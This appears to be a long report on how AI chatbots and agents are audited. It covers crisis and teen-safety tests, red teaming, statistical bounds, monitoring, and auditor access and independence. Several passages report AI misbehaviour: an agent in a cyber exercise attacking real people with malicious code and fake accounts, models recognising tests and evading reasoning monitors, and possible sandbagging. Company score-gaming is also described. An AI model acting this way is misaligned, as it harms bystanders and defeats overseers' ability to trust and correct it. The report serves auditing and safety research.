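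The transcripts also end when the user leaves, so Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anybody's mind. It suggests interviewing people afterwards, and cites a UK AI Security Institute study which found that people are very likely to follow AI guidance, even when the stakes are high. If that is right, a sycophantic answer about leaving a partner could have serious consequences that counting such answers does not measure.

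### Loneliness and other slow effects

Some effects take weeks to appear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised study in which a team from MIT and OpenAI looked for such effects in 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

The researchers assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject), which made nine groups. They asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

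Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversations did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. Across all groups, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

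The researchers assigned the version and the kind of conversation at random, but participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so that last result has several possible explanations. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may chat more, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare kinds of chatbot use but couldn't show whether using a chatbot leaves people lonelier than not using one.

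A future trial could randomly give some people a daily time limit and others no chatbot. It would need to last longer than four weeks to detect slow changes in friendships, and the provider might replace the model before the trial ended. Average results from volunteers are also weak evidence about people in a crisis or minors, whom the section "Testing for serious harm to users and others" covers.

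### What each method costs

| Method | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Hundreds or thousands of participants | Slow, so the model may be out of date when the results appear |
| Task with planted errors | Dozens of participants, and experts to write believable errors | People expect errors and check more than usual |
| Simulated users | Mostly the provider's charges for running the models | They tend to explain themselves better than people do |
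| Analysis of real conversations | Little per conversation, but the auditor needs access to private data | No record of what people did next |
| Field test | Recruiting testers, marking their chats and following them up | Everybody asks something different, so results are hard to compare |

The cost of a trial depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. The formula in "Testing how well the system performs" for comparing two audits gives about 240 people per group to detect a difference between 47 and 34.5 per cent, and about 1,530 to detect one between 45 and 40 per cent. If each person spends half an hour and earns $15 an hour, paying both groups costs about $3,600 for the larger difference and $23,000 for the smaller. Recruiting participants and paying experts to write and mark the cases cost extra.

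### Three levels of testing in NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) combines tests with and without people. In its pilot, which NIST (2025) describes, five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used three everyday tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. For example, an application that had to avoid revealing television plots stood in for one that has to protect private information. Testing took place at three levels, shown here for the meal planner:

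- **Model testing** checks claimed abilities with prepared prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers that suit somebody with a nut allergy.
- **Red teaming**, a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail, had people try to get recipes with ingredients that the user had ruled out.
- **Field testing** had people plan a meal around their own diet and chat for as long as they liked. They then rated the application's accuracy, said whether they trusted it, and estimated how likely they were to cook the meal.

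Expert annotators marked 508 conversations from all three levels. NIST combined their marks with the testers' questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published three examples, whose scores are comparable only within a row because each row is a different application and task.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, annotators only | Field testing, users only |
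|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

The three levels of testing gave different results. The meal planner did worst on the prepared prompts and best with ordinary users, while the television application did the opposite. An auditor who had run only the prepared prompts, the cheapest level, would have judged the meal planner too harshly and the television application too leniently. The overall score in these examples is the worst of the three levels' scores, which is a cautious choice.

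Users of the meal planner also saw less risk than the annotators did. They may have missed errors in the recipes, but the scores don't prove this because the two groups answered different questions. In 111 of the 741 judgements in the first round of marking, the annotators could not determine whether an application had broken its rules.

ARIA was still part of NIST's evaluation work in March 2026, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). The pilot's field test asked people what they would probably do but did not check what they did. That gap matters for the benefits agency, which has the records to check. In its own field test, the agency could ask 200 chatbot users for permission to compare their chats with their case files two months later. A caseworker could then count how many eligible people never applied.

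## Testing for serious harm to users and others

If the benefits chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for an office, an applicant wastes a morning. If an applicant writes that there is no point going on without food assistance, and the chatbot answers with a list of documents to bring, she could die. Both count as one error in an accuracy score, so auditors have to test for severe harm separately.

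| Harm | Example of a failure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Poor handling of a crisis | A chatbot misses signs that a user is suicidal, or agrees with a delusion | Clinicians, who write the criteria and mark a sample of conversations |
| Unsuitable conduct with minors | It plays a romantic partner, or encourages a teenager to confide in it instead of in people | Clinicians who treat adolescents |
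| Dangerous advice | It suggests a supplement in place of prescribed medicine | Experts in the subject, such as doctors |
| Help with serious wrongdoing | It gives somebody practical help with a planned attack | Specialists in that kind of crime, guided by the law and the provider's rules |
| Harmful actions by agents | An AI agent deceives or attacks people who have nothing to do with its task | Whoever sets the task, by writing down its limits beforehand |

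Auditors have less guidance on testing for serious harm than on testing for discrimination, where they can at least start from the four-fifths rule. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, many researchers still rely on the principle that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Auditors need more definite criteria, written down before the test. These should also cover excessive caution, because a chatbot that gave a crisis number to everyone who mentioned a bad day would pass a test that counted only missed warning signs.

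### A test of crisis conversations

A single question is a poor test of how a chatbot handles a crisis, because people often hint at first and say more later. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, examined VERA-MH, an open-source test that uses whole conversations. They work at Spring Health, the mental health company that developed it. Their study went as follows:

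1. Clinicians wrote ten profiles of imaginary users, who ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk, and from people who speak openly to people who only hint.
2. A language model played each user and talked to a chatbot for up to 20 turns.
3. Three clinicians read each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. They judged whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do.
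4. On each point they chose between "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm". One harmful act, such as discouraging the user from seeking help, was enough for the lowest grade. A needless alarm counted as suboptimal.
5. An AI grader marked the same conversations, and the researchers compared its grades with the clinicians'.

The 90 conversations were with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. According to the main AI grader, the chatbot failed in half of the conversations to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

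The clinicians agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77), and all three gave the same grade in 75 per cent of cases. But when two disagreed, the most common split was between the best grade and the worst. The four AI graders matched the clinicians' majority about equally well (0.77 to 0.82), yet they missed 15 to 23 per cent of the "high potential for harm" grades.

Clinicians found the simulated users repetitive, and the clinicians' impression of how openly a user spoke matched that user's profile in only 37 per cent of ratings. The test may therefore not properly cover people who only hint at their risk, which makes it the hardest to recognise.

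Adding graders would not necessarily settle disagreements among them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health and disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each psychiatrist had a consistent view of good care, so averaging their scores would hide a real dispute. An auditor could instead publish both the share of replies that most clinicians called harmful and the share that at least one did.

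### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) after updating GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT. It estimated how many users show signs of distress in a given week. It also tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of distress, using an automated grader to measure how often the answers complied with its guidelines.

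| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Old version complied | New version complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

Although only 0.15 per cent of users indicate a suicide plan or intent, Bentley and colleagues put their number at roughly 1.2 million a week.

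OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations in which the model was likely to fail, so the 9 per cent failure rate does not show how often users got a bad answer. It estimated that faulty answers about suicide and self-harm in real traffic had fallen by 65 per cent after the update. But it gave no rate for before or after, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people still received faulty answers.

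OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model and to grade it, so a high score shows that the model learned the guidelines but doesn't show whether they are right. As a separate check, clinicians compared more than 1,800 answers and found that the model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If half the answers were undesirable, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

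### An independent test with simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with users aged 13 to 17. The researchers work at Vals AI, an evaluation company, and at Stanford University. They list several earlier tests for minors, some of which, such as MinorBench and SproutBench, don't score whole conversations.

Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and in each one a language model played a teenager talking to the chatbot for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. If the chatbot refused to diagnose the teenager, for example, the teenager accepted this in one copy and pressed for an answer in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from how the teenager behaved.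 An AI grader then marked each conversation as pass, partial or fail on whichever of 22 criteria applied.

Every chatbot took the test twice, once without instructions and once with a system prompt for teenagers. This prompt gave the user's age, put safety first and told the chatbot to encourage the teenager to seek support from people they trust.

| Criterion | Failure rate without the prompt | With the prompt |
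|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

The prompt worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. It did not improve how chatbots handled indirect signs of suicide risk, and chatbots given the prompt still failed the criterion on mental health diagnoses in 60 per cent of the cases where it applied. A deployer with teenage users has good reason to add such a prompt, but should test the result. The deployer also has to know which users are teenagers, whereas the researchers told the chatbot.

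Failures became more common when the teenager pushed back, which an auditor who stopped at the first refusal would have missed. Without the prompt, the failure rate rose by about 12 percentage points on both substance misuse and mental health diagnosis, and by about 10 on medication advice. Even with the prompt, it rose by 10 points on mental health diagnosis.

The overall failure rate of 43.3 per cent partly reflects how the researchers counted failures. They counted a criterion as failed for a whole scenario if the chatbot failed it in any copy, so each extra copy gave it another chance to fail. In the copies where they compared accepting help with declining it, the failure rates without the prompt were only 20 and 24 per cent. The AI grader also agreed imperfectly with the clinicians, with agreement of 0.66 on the 58 judgements that tested how it graded replies rather than whether a criterion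 applied. No teenagers checked whether the simulated messages sounded real.

Still, the chatbots differed widely. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62 per cent, a gap probably too large to be explained by grading errors. This result could help a company choose a model for a product that teenagers use.

### Turning a red-team finding into a repeatable test

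Red teaming can uncover failures that scenario writers didn't think of, but a finding is of little use to the next auditor unless someone can reproduce it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studied how people and AI agents can share this work, with a shopping assistant built on Gemini 2.5 as the target.

| Task | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
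| Find an attack | Proposed messages, with a reason for each | Used, edited or ignored them |
| Read the replies | Nothing | Decided whether to continue |
| Identify failures | Flagged possible failures and rated their severity | Confirmed or dismissed them |
| Write the report | Drafted it | Edited and submitted it |
| Combine the reports | Grouped them by attack, failure and product | Decided which ones mattered |

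Seventy-one students, most of them new to red teaming, each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with the agents' help and 12 minutes without. Their average success rate was 14.2 per cent with help and 4.0 per cent without.

Some of that increase may come from how the students judged the replies, because they decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded. When they had help, they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. When an agent flagged a failure, their choice of category matched the agent's 96 per cent of the time. The agent probably raised many false alarms, since it flagged 275 of 310 exchanges and the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. Auditors could reduce the agent's influence by recording their own verdict before they see its verdict.

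Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems professionally. They wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix, and a rerun of that kind needs a record of:

- the goal of the attack and every message, in order
- the context, such as the product and the type of customer
- the basis for calling the reply a failure
- which parts an agent produced, and what the auditor accepted or changed
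- the versions of the system under test and of the auditing agents, since either may have changed

Suppose a tester tells the shopping assistant that her mother can't afford her diabetes medicine and asks which supplements her mother could take instead, and the assistant recommends one. The auditor can turn this into a test by first writing down a claim, such as "the assistant never offers a supplement as a replacement for prescribed medicine". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of claim as one that names the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. Here the criterion could be that the assistant makes no such recommendation in 200 attempts.

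The auditor then sends the original message many times before and after the fix, along with variations in which the customer mentions other medicines or pushes back. The auditor should hide some variations from the developers, who might otherwise fix only the sentence that failed. A few harmless questions about vitamins would show whether the assistant now refuses too often.

Long conversations are harder to repeat because the system may answer differently the second time, so the next scripted message may no longer make sense. Auditors can have the new system continue the old conversation from the decisive message, as in Anthropic's test for sycophancy. This gives the cleanest comparison. They can also have a simulated user pursue the same goal from the start, which is closer to real use but makes it harder to tell why the result changed.

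### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a chatbot gets through 3,000 crisis conversations without a single failure. If it fails in a share $p$ of such conversations, independently each time, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes the chance exactly 5 per cent. For $n$ conversations,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

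because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 conversations the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

| Conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
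| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A system with no failures in 3,000 test conversations could thus still fail in up to 1,000 of every million. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1,580 in a million.

In practice the bound is often too optimistic. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of failures, the bound rises from 1,000 to 1,250 in a million. Repeated scenarios are a bigger problem. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each still covers only 30 situations, as with the 30 questions in the news audit. Even if the test finds no failures, the system could still fail in nearly one in ten other situations.

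The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Auditors can find failures faster by choosing hard cases, as OpenAI did, but the results then don't directly give the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Judging agents by what they do

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why it is not enough for an auditor to ask a model whether an action would be harmful.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. To measure the most the models could do, AISI left internet access on and switched off the providers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took actions outside the exercise that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos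 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

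As more information was added, the model said more often, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every observed run. An auditor who had only questioned the model would have thought it much safer than it was.

A direct prohibition worked better. When the summary also told the model not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is still a lot after an explicit instruction, although the instruction might have had more effect in the system prompt.

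Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the others in 8 per cent or fewer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In their recorded reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse where the obstacles are smaller, so auditors should also read the records of runs in which the model did not attempt an attack. The newer Claude models' low rates are also hard to interpret, because these models more often suspected a test ("Who audits, and what they are allowed to see").

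Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation, though one could object that such a model has done nothing wrong. I think they are right, because Mythos 5 wrongly dismissed a real person as simulated.

Mock and colleagues found a milder gap between recognising a risk and acting on it. They examined the reasoning that nine chatbots produced before replying to the simulated teenagers. When a chatbot noticed no risk, 66 per cent of replies failed. When it noticed a risk but did not plan every step the situation required, the failure rate was not much lower, at 58 per cent. When it planned every required step, the rate was 14 per cent.

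### Why tests need live monitoring

Even a large test can easily miss a rare failure. If a chatbot fails in 1 of every 10,000 crisis conversations, a test of 3,000 such conversations has a 74 per cent chance of finding no failures, while a million real ones would contain about 100. People also use systems in ways that no tester expected. Somebody therefore has to monitor the system in use to find the failures that testing misses and stop them while they are happening.

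AISI had no monitoring designed to follow its exercise live. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has since begun to introduce monitoring that can block such actions as they occur, along with tighter limits on internet access.

Monitoring for rare events produces many false alarms. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. In a million messages, a filter that recognised 99 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of all others would flag 495 messages correctly and 9,995 wrongly. Only about one flagged message in 21 would contain such signs.

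Auditors can search a large set of logs by running a broad scan and then checking the flagged logs more carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through 481 million transcripts, mainly from the company's own tests and training, for cases in which a model had broken into real systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out the set of transcripts that contained it. Auditors should therefore check that the logs are complete before reviewing them.

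The benefits agency could use a filter to check every message for signs of crisis and have a trained caseworker read the flagged ones the same day. A random sample of unflagged messages would reveal almost nothing about what the filter misses, because in the example above only 5 in nearly a million would be real warnings. The agency would learn more by testing the filter on messages that clinicians have written for this purpose, including some that only hint at suicide. When the caseworker finds that the chatbot has handled a real crisis badly, the auditor can remove the personal details from the conversation and add it to the next test.

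## Who audits, and what they are allowed to see

A caseworker at the benefits agency can read what applicants write to the chatbot and check what happened to their claims, but can't see how the provider trained the model or the results of the provider's own tests. The provider's staff can see both, but probably know little about Indiana's policy manual. Each kind of auditor sees a different part of the system and has different reasons to misjudge it.

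| Auditor | What they can see | What they are good at finding | What may bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Potentially everything, including unreleased versions | Faults, early enough to fix them cheaply | Pressure to approve a launch |
| Paid outside auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Problems and false claims that insiders overlook | The wish to win the next contract |
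| Government bodies | Whatever the law or an agreement with the company gives them | Risks that call for secret knowledge, such as weapons | Politics, and reliance on companies' cooperation |
| Researchers | Usually what any customer sees | Discrimination, and questions that nobody paid them to ask | Striking results are easier to publish |
| Users | Their own conversations | Faults in everyday use | They miss some errors and may enjoy flattery |

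Verma, Padh and Thelisson write in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that internal audits mainly help a company improve its product and comply with regulations. Outsiders tend not to trust them, partly because companies rarely share the results. Brundage and colleagues add that close-knit teams may suppress their doubts, and that safety staff can come under pressure to test less or approve a system early.

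Users can be the first to notice a problem, as they were when Claude Code got worse in spring 2026. Researchers can investigate whatever they like, but a company may suspend their accounts if a test looks like misuse. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "safe harbours", which would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and suspensions.

They also want private organisations to do most of the auditing while governments set the rules. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and that private auditing spreads power over AI more widely. The expertise argument looks weaker in Britain. By their own figures, the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, while two well-known private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have at most about 50 and 20 employees. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research,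 which could gain business from a private system.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Claim | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The chatbot answers 93 per cent of benefit questions correctly | Its answers, from the product that applicants use |
| An applicant's name changes the answer | Its answers to matched cases |
| Spanish speakers lose benefits more often | The agency's case files |
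| The model refuses dangerous requests even if a filter fails | A version with the filters switched off |
| The provider published its bad test results as well as its good ones | Logs of every test run |
| The provider follows its own rules before a launch | Decision records and interviews with staff |
| The model does not deliberately underperform in tests | Its reasoning and inner workings, though even these may not settle the matter |
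| The provider has no undisclosed, riskier model | Records of how it uses all its computing hardware |

Auditors can test many claims about performance and discrimination using outputs alone. They can check an answer about household income without knowing how the model produced it, and Facchini's audit of investment decisions needed only the models' replies. But auditors can seldom tell from outputs what caused a gap between groups. If they find no dangerous answers, they also can't tell from outputs whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter blocked such answers.

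SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where this difference mattered. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested the model with several combinations of safeguards before OpenAI released it. With all the production safeguards on, the system always refused a set of requests about evading biological screening. With the separate filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. An auditor with an ordinary account would have seen only refusals and not known that they depended almost entirely on the filters.

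An auditor checking a claim about how a company behaves needs access to both records and staff. A written rule may allow the safety team to stop a launch, but the auditor has to ask staff whether anyone has ever felt able to do so. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Scientific American, September 2026).

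An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, a provider may run its public chatbot carefully while giving one large customer a version with weaker safeguards. Or it may protect the chatbot well but store the model's parameters insecurely, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

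### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They designed the levels for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the previous one.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
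| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system, with filters on or off; some internal information; interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
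| 3, high | Several years | All models, parameters and training data; authority to examine any decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At level 1, the auditor might test the system for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would also rerun some of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one in use.

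METR (2026) had access similar to level 1 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with answers to a risk questionnaire and the model's unedited reasoning.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. A company might count as leading if, at some point in the past year, it had produced a system within three months of the best. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, given investment in secure access and standard methods.

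They do not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet, for three reasons:

- **Completeness.** The auditor has to establish that the company has left nothing important out. This is hard when somebody could carry a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick.
- **Continuous monitoring.** A company can switch off a safety feature in a moment, so the auditor has to learn of changes as they happen.
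- **Secrecy.** The records that would convince a sceptic are often the ones that a company or government most needs to protect.

Some partial solutions exist. Rewards for whistleblowers would make it riskier to hide a model, and a full account of computing use would limit how large a hidden model could be. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computation to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried evaluations in which neither side sees the other's secrets, though only with small systems not used in production. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

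These levels would not suit the benefits agency, which makes no models and could hardly justify spending $300,000 to audit one chatbot. It would do better to ask the provider for a summary of its latest audit, including the audit's level, and spend its own money on testing the chatbot's answers.

### When the audited company pays and chooses

A company that can choose its auditor has a reason to avoid strict ones, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

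In AI, even an unpaid evaluator can face similar pressure because it needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model. METR disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. The disclosure is useful, but readers still can't tell whether the review changed what METR published.

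Disclosure is the easiest remedy to introduce. An auditor can publish who paid, what access the company gave and who approved the report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and SecureBio, requires members to disclose conflicts of interest under its first standard, AEF-1, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Standard contracts would also make it harder for a company to look for the auditor with the easiest terms.

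A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an AI company and its auditor, so that they don't audit recent colleagues or a company they are about to join. Brundage and colleagues also say that a lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the audited company. Because so many experts have worked for AI companies or own shares in them, Brundage and colleagues would let some of these experts do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor, provided the experts disclose their interests.

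Limits on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client are harder to apply. In other industries, a common warning threshold is 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and there are few frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

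Insurers, business customers or a regulator-run fund could pay for audits instead. Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But they have less reason to care about harms that nobody claims for, such as when an eligible family gives up after a wrong answer from the benefits chatbot. A levy on the whole industry would avoid this problem only if the companies no longer chose their auditors. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on which arrangement works best and do not recommend one, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

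They recommend an overseer of auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. An equivalent for AI could set standards, have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and withdraw the credentials of auditors who do poor work. This looks like the most useful of the remedies because it would give auditors something to lose by being lenient. But it would not remove the conflict of interest, and financial auditing has continued to struggle with such conflicts since the reform.

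### Cost, secrecy and too few experts

The cost of an audit matters most to small companies. A start-up that can't afford even a level 1 audit might not launch its product. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues don't propose the same level for everyone. If only the careful companies pay for audits, the careless ones gain an advantage.

Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Other industries deal with this by having auditors work on the company's premises, or by dividing sensitive material so that no auditor sees all of it. The company can then publish a summary, and the auditor can confirm that it is fair. METR has done something similar by reading an unredacted safety document and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

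The shortage of auditors may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, so those few hundred people would soon all be occupied. Demand will also rise soon, because six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 ("What laws and standards require"). Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

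Auditors also have little time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and got updated versions on 6 November. It finished its report on 13 November, four days before the release. The schedule allowed one important weakness to be found and fixed, but left little time to deal with any problem found late.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. The evaluators would have more time and could talk to staff, but they might befriend the people they are supposed to criticise. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". American regulators already place inspectors inside large banks and nuclear plants, so the arrangement is at least workable. Rotating the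 evaluators between companies would probably reduce the danger, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

Amodei would let the evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects disputes over redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical. An independent arbitrator, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for such disputes, would be safer than leaving the decision to the company.

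### When companies know the test

Even an independent auditor with plenty of access can get a misleading result by repeating a test that the company knows well. The company may train its model on similar questions or fix only the failures that the last audit found, which raises the score more than it improves the system.

A company can also re-run an evaluation under different conditions to get the highest result, which improves the score without changing the model. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University described this practice to Fortune (2026). They also complained that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave barely any details of an internal test for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The card did not even give the number of questions in the test.

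Suppose the benefits chatbot is 93 per cent accurate. If the provider tests ten equally accurate configurations, each on a different set of 400 questions, the best of the ten scores will average about 95 per cent through luck alone. An auditor can recognise this from all ten results, but not from the best one alone.

Fresh questions help because a company cannot prepare for them. OpenAI followed this principle when it tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data, to check whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to keep auditors' questions or train on them. Auditors can add distinctive text to the questions and may later be able to use it to tell whether a company broke that promise.

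A company cannot prepare a special version or pay unusual attention to the system on the day of an audit if the audit is unannounced. Unannounced audits work best after release, when the auditor can test the same product that everyone else uses. Before release, the company has to supply the model, so it always knows that a test is coming.

### When models recognise the test

A model may detect signs that a situation is artificial and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated text suggesting that it was being tested, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but concluded that it urgently needed to make its tests more realistic.

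Newer models make the problem worse. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz notes that, according to the same card, the new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An auditor who counts how often a model writes "this looks like a test" may therefore miss many cases of awareness, and a lower count would not prove that the model had become less aware.

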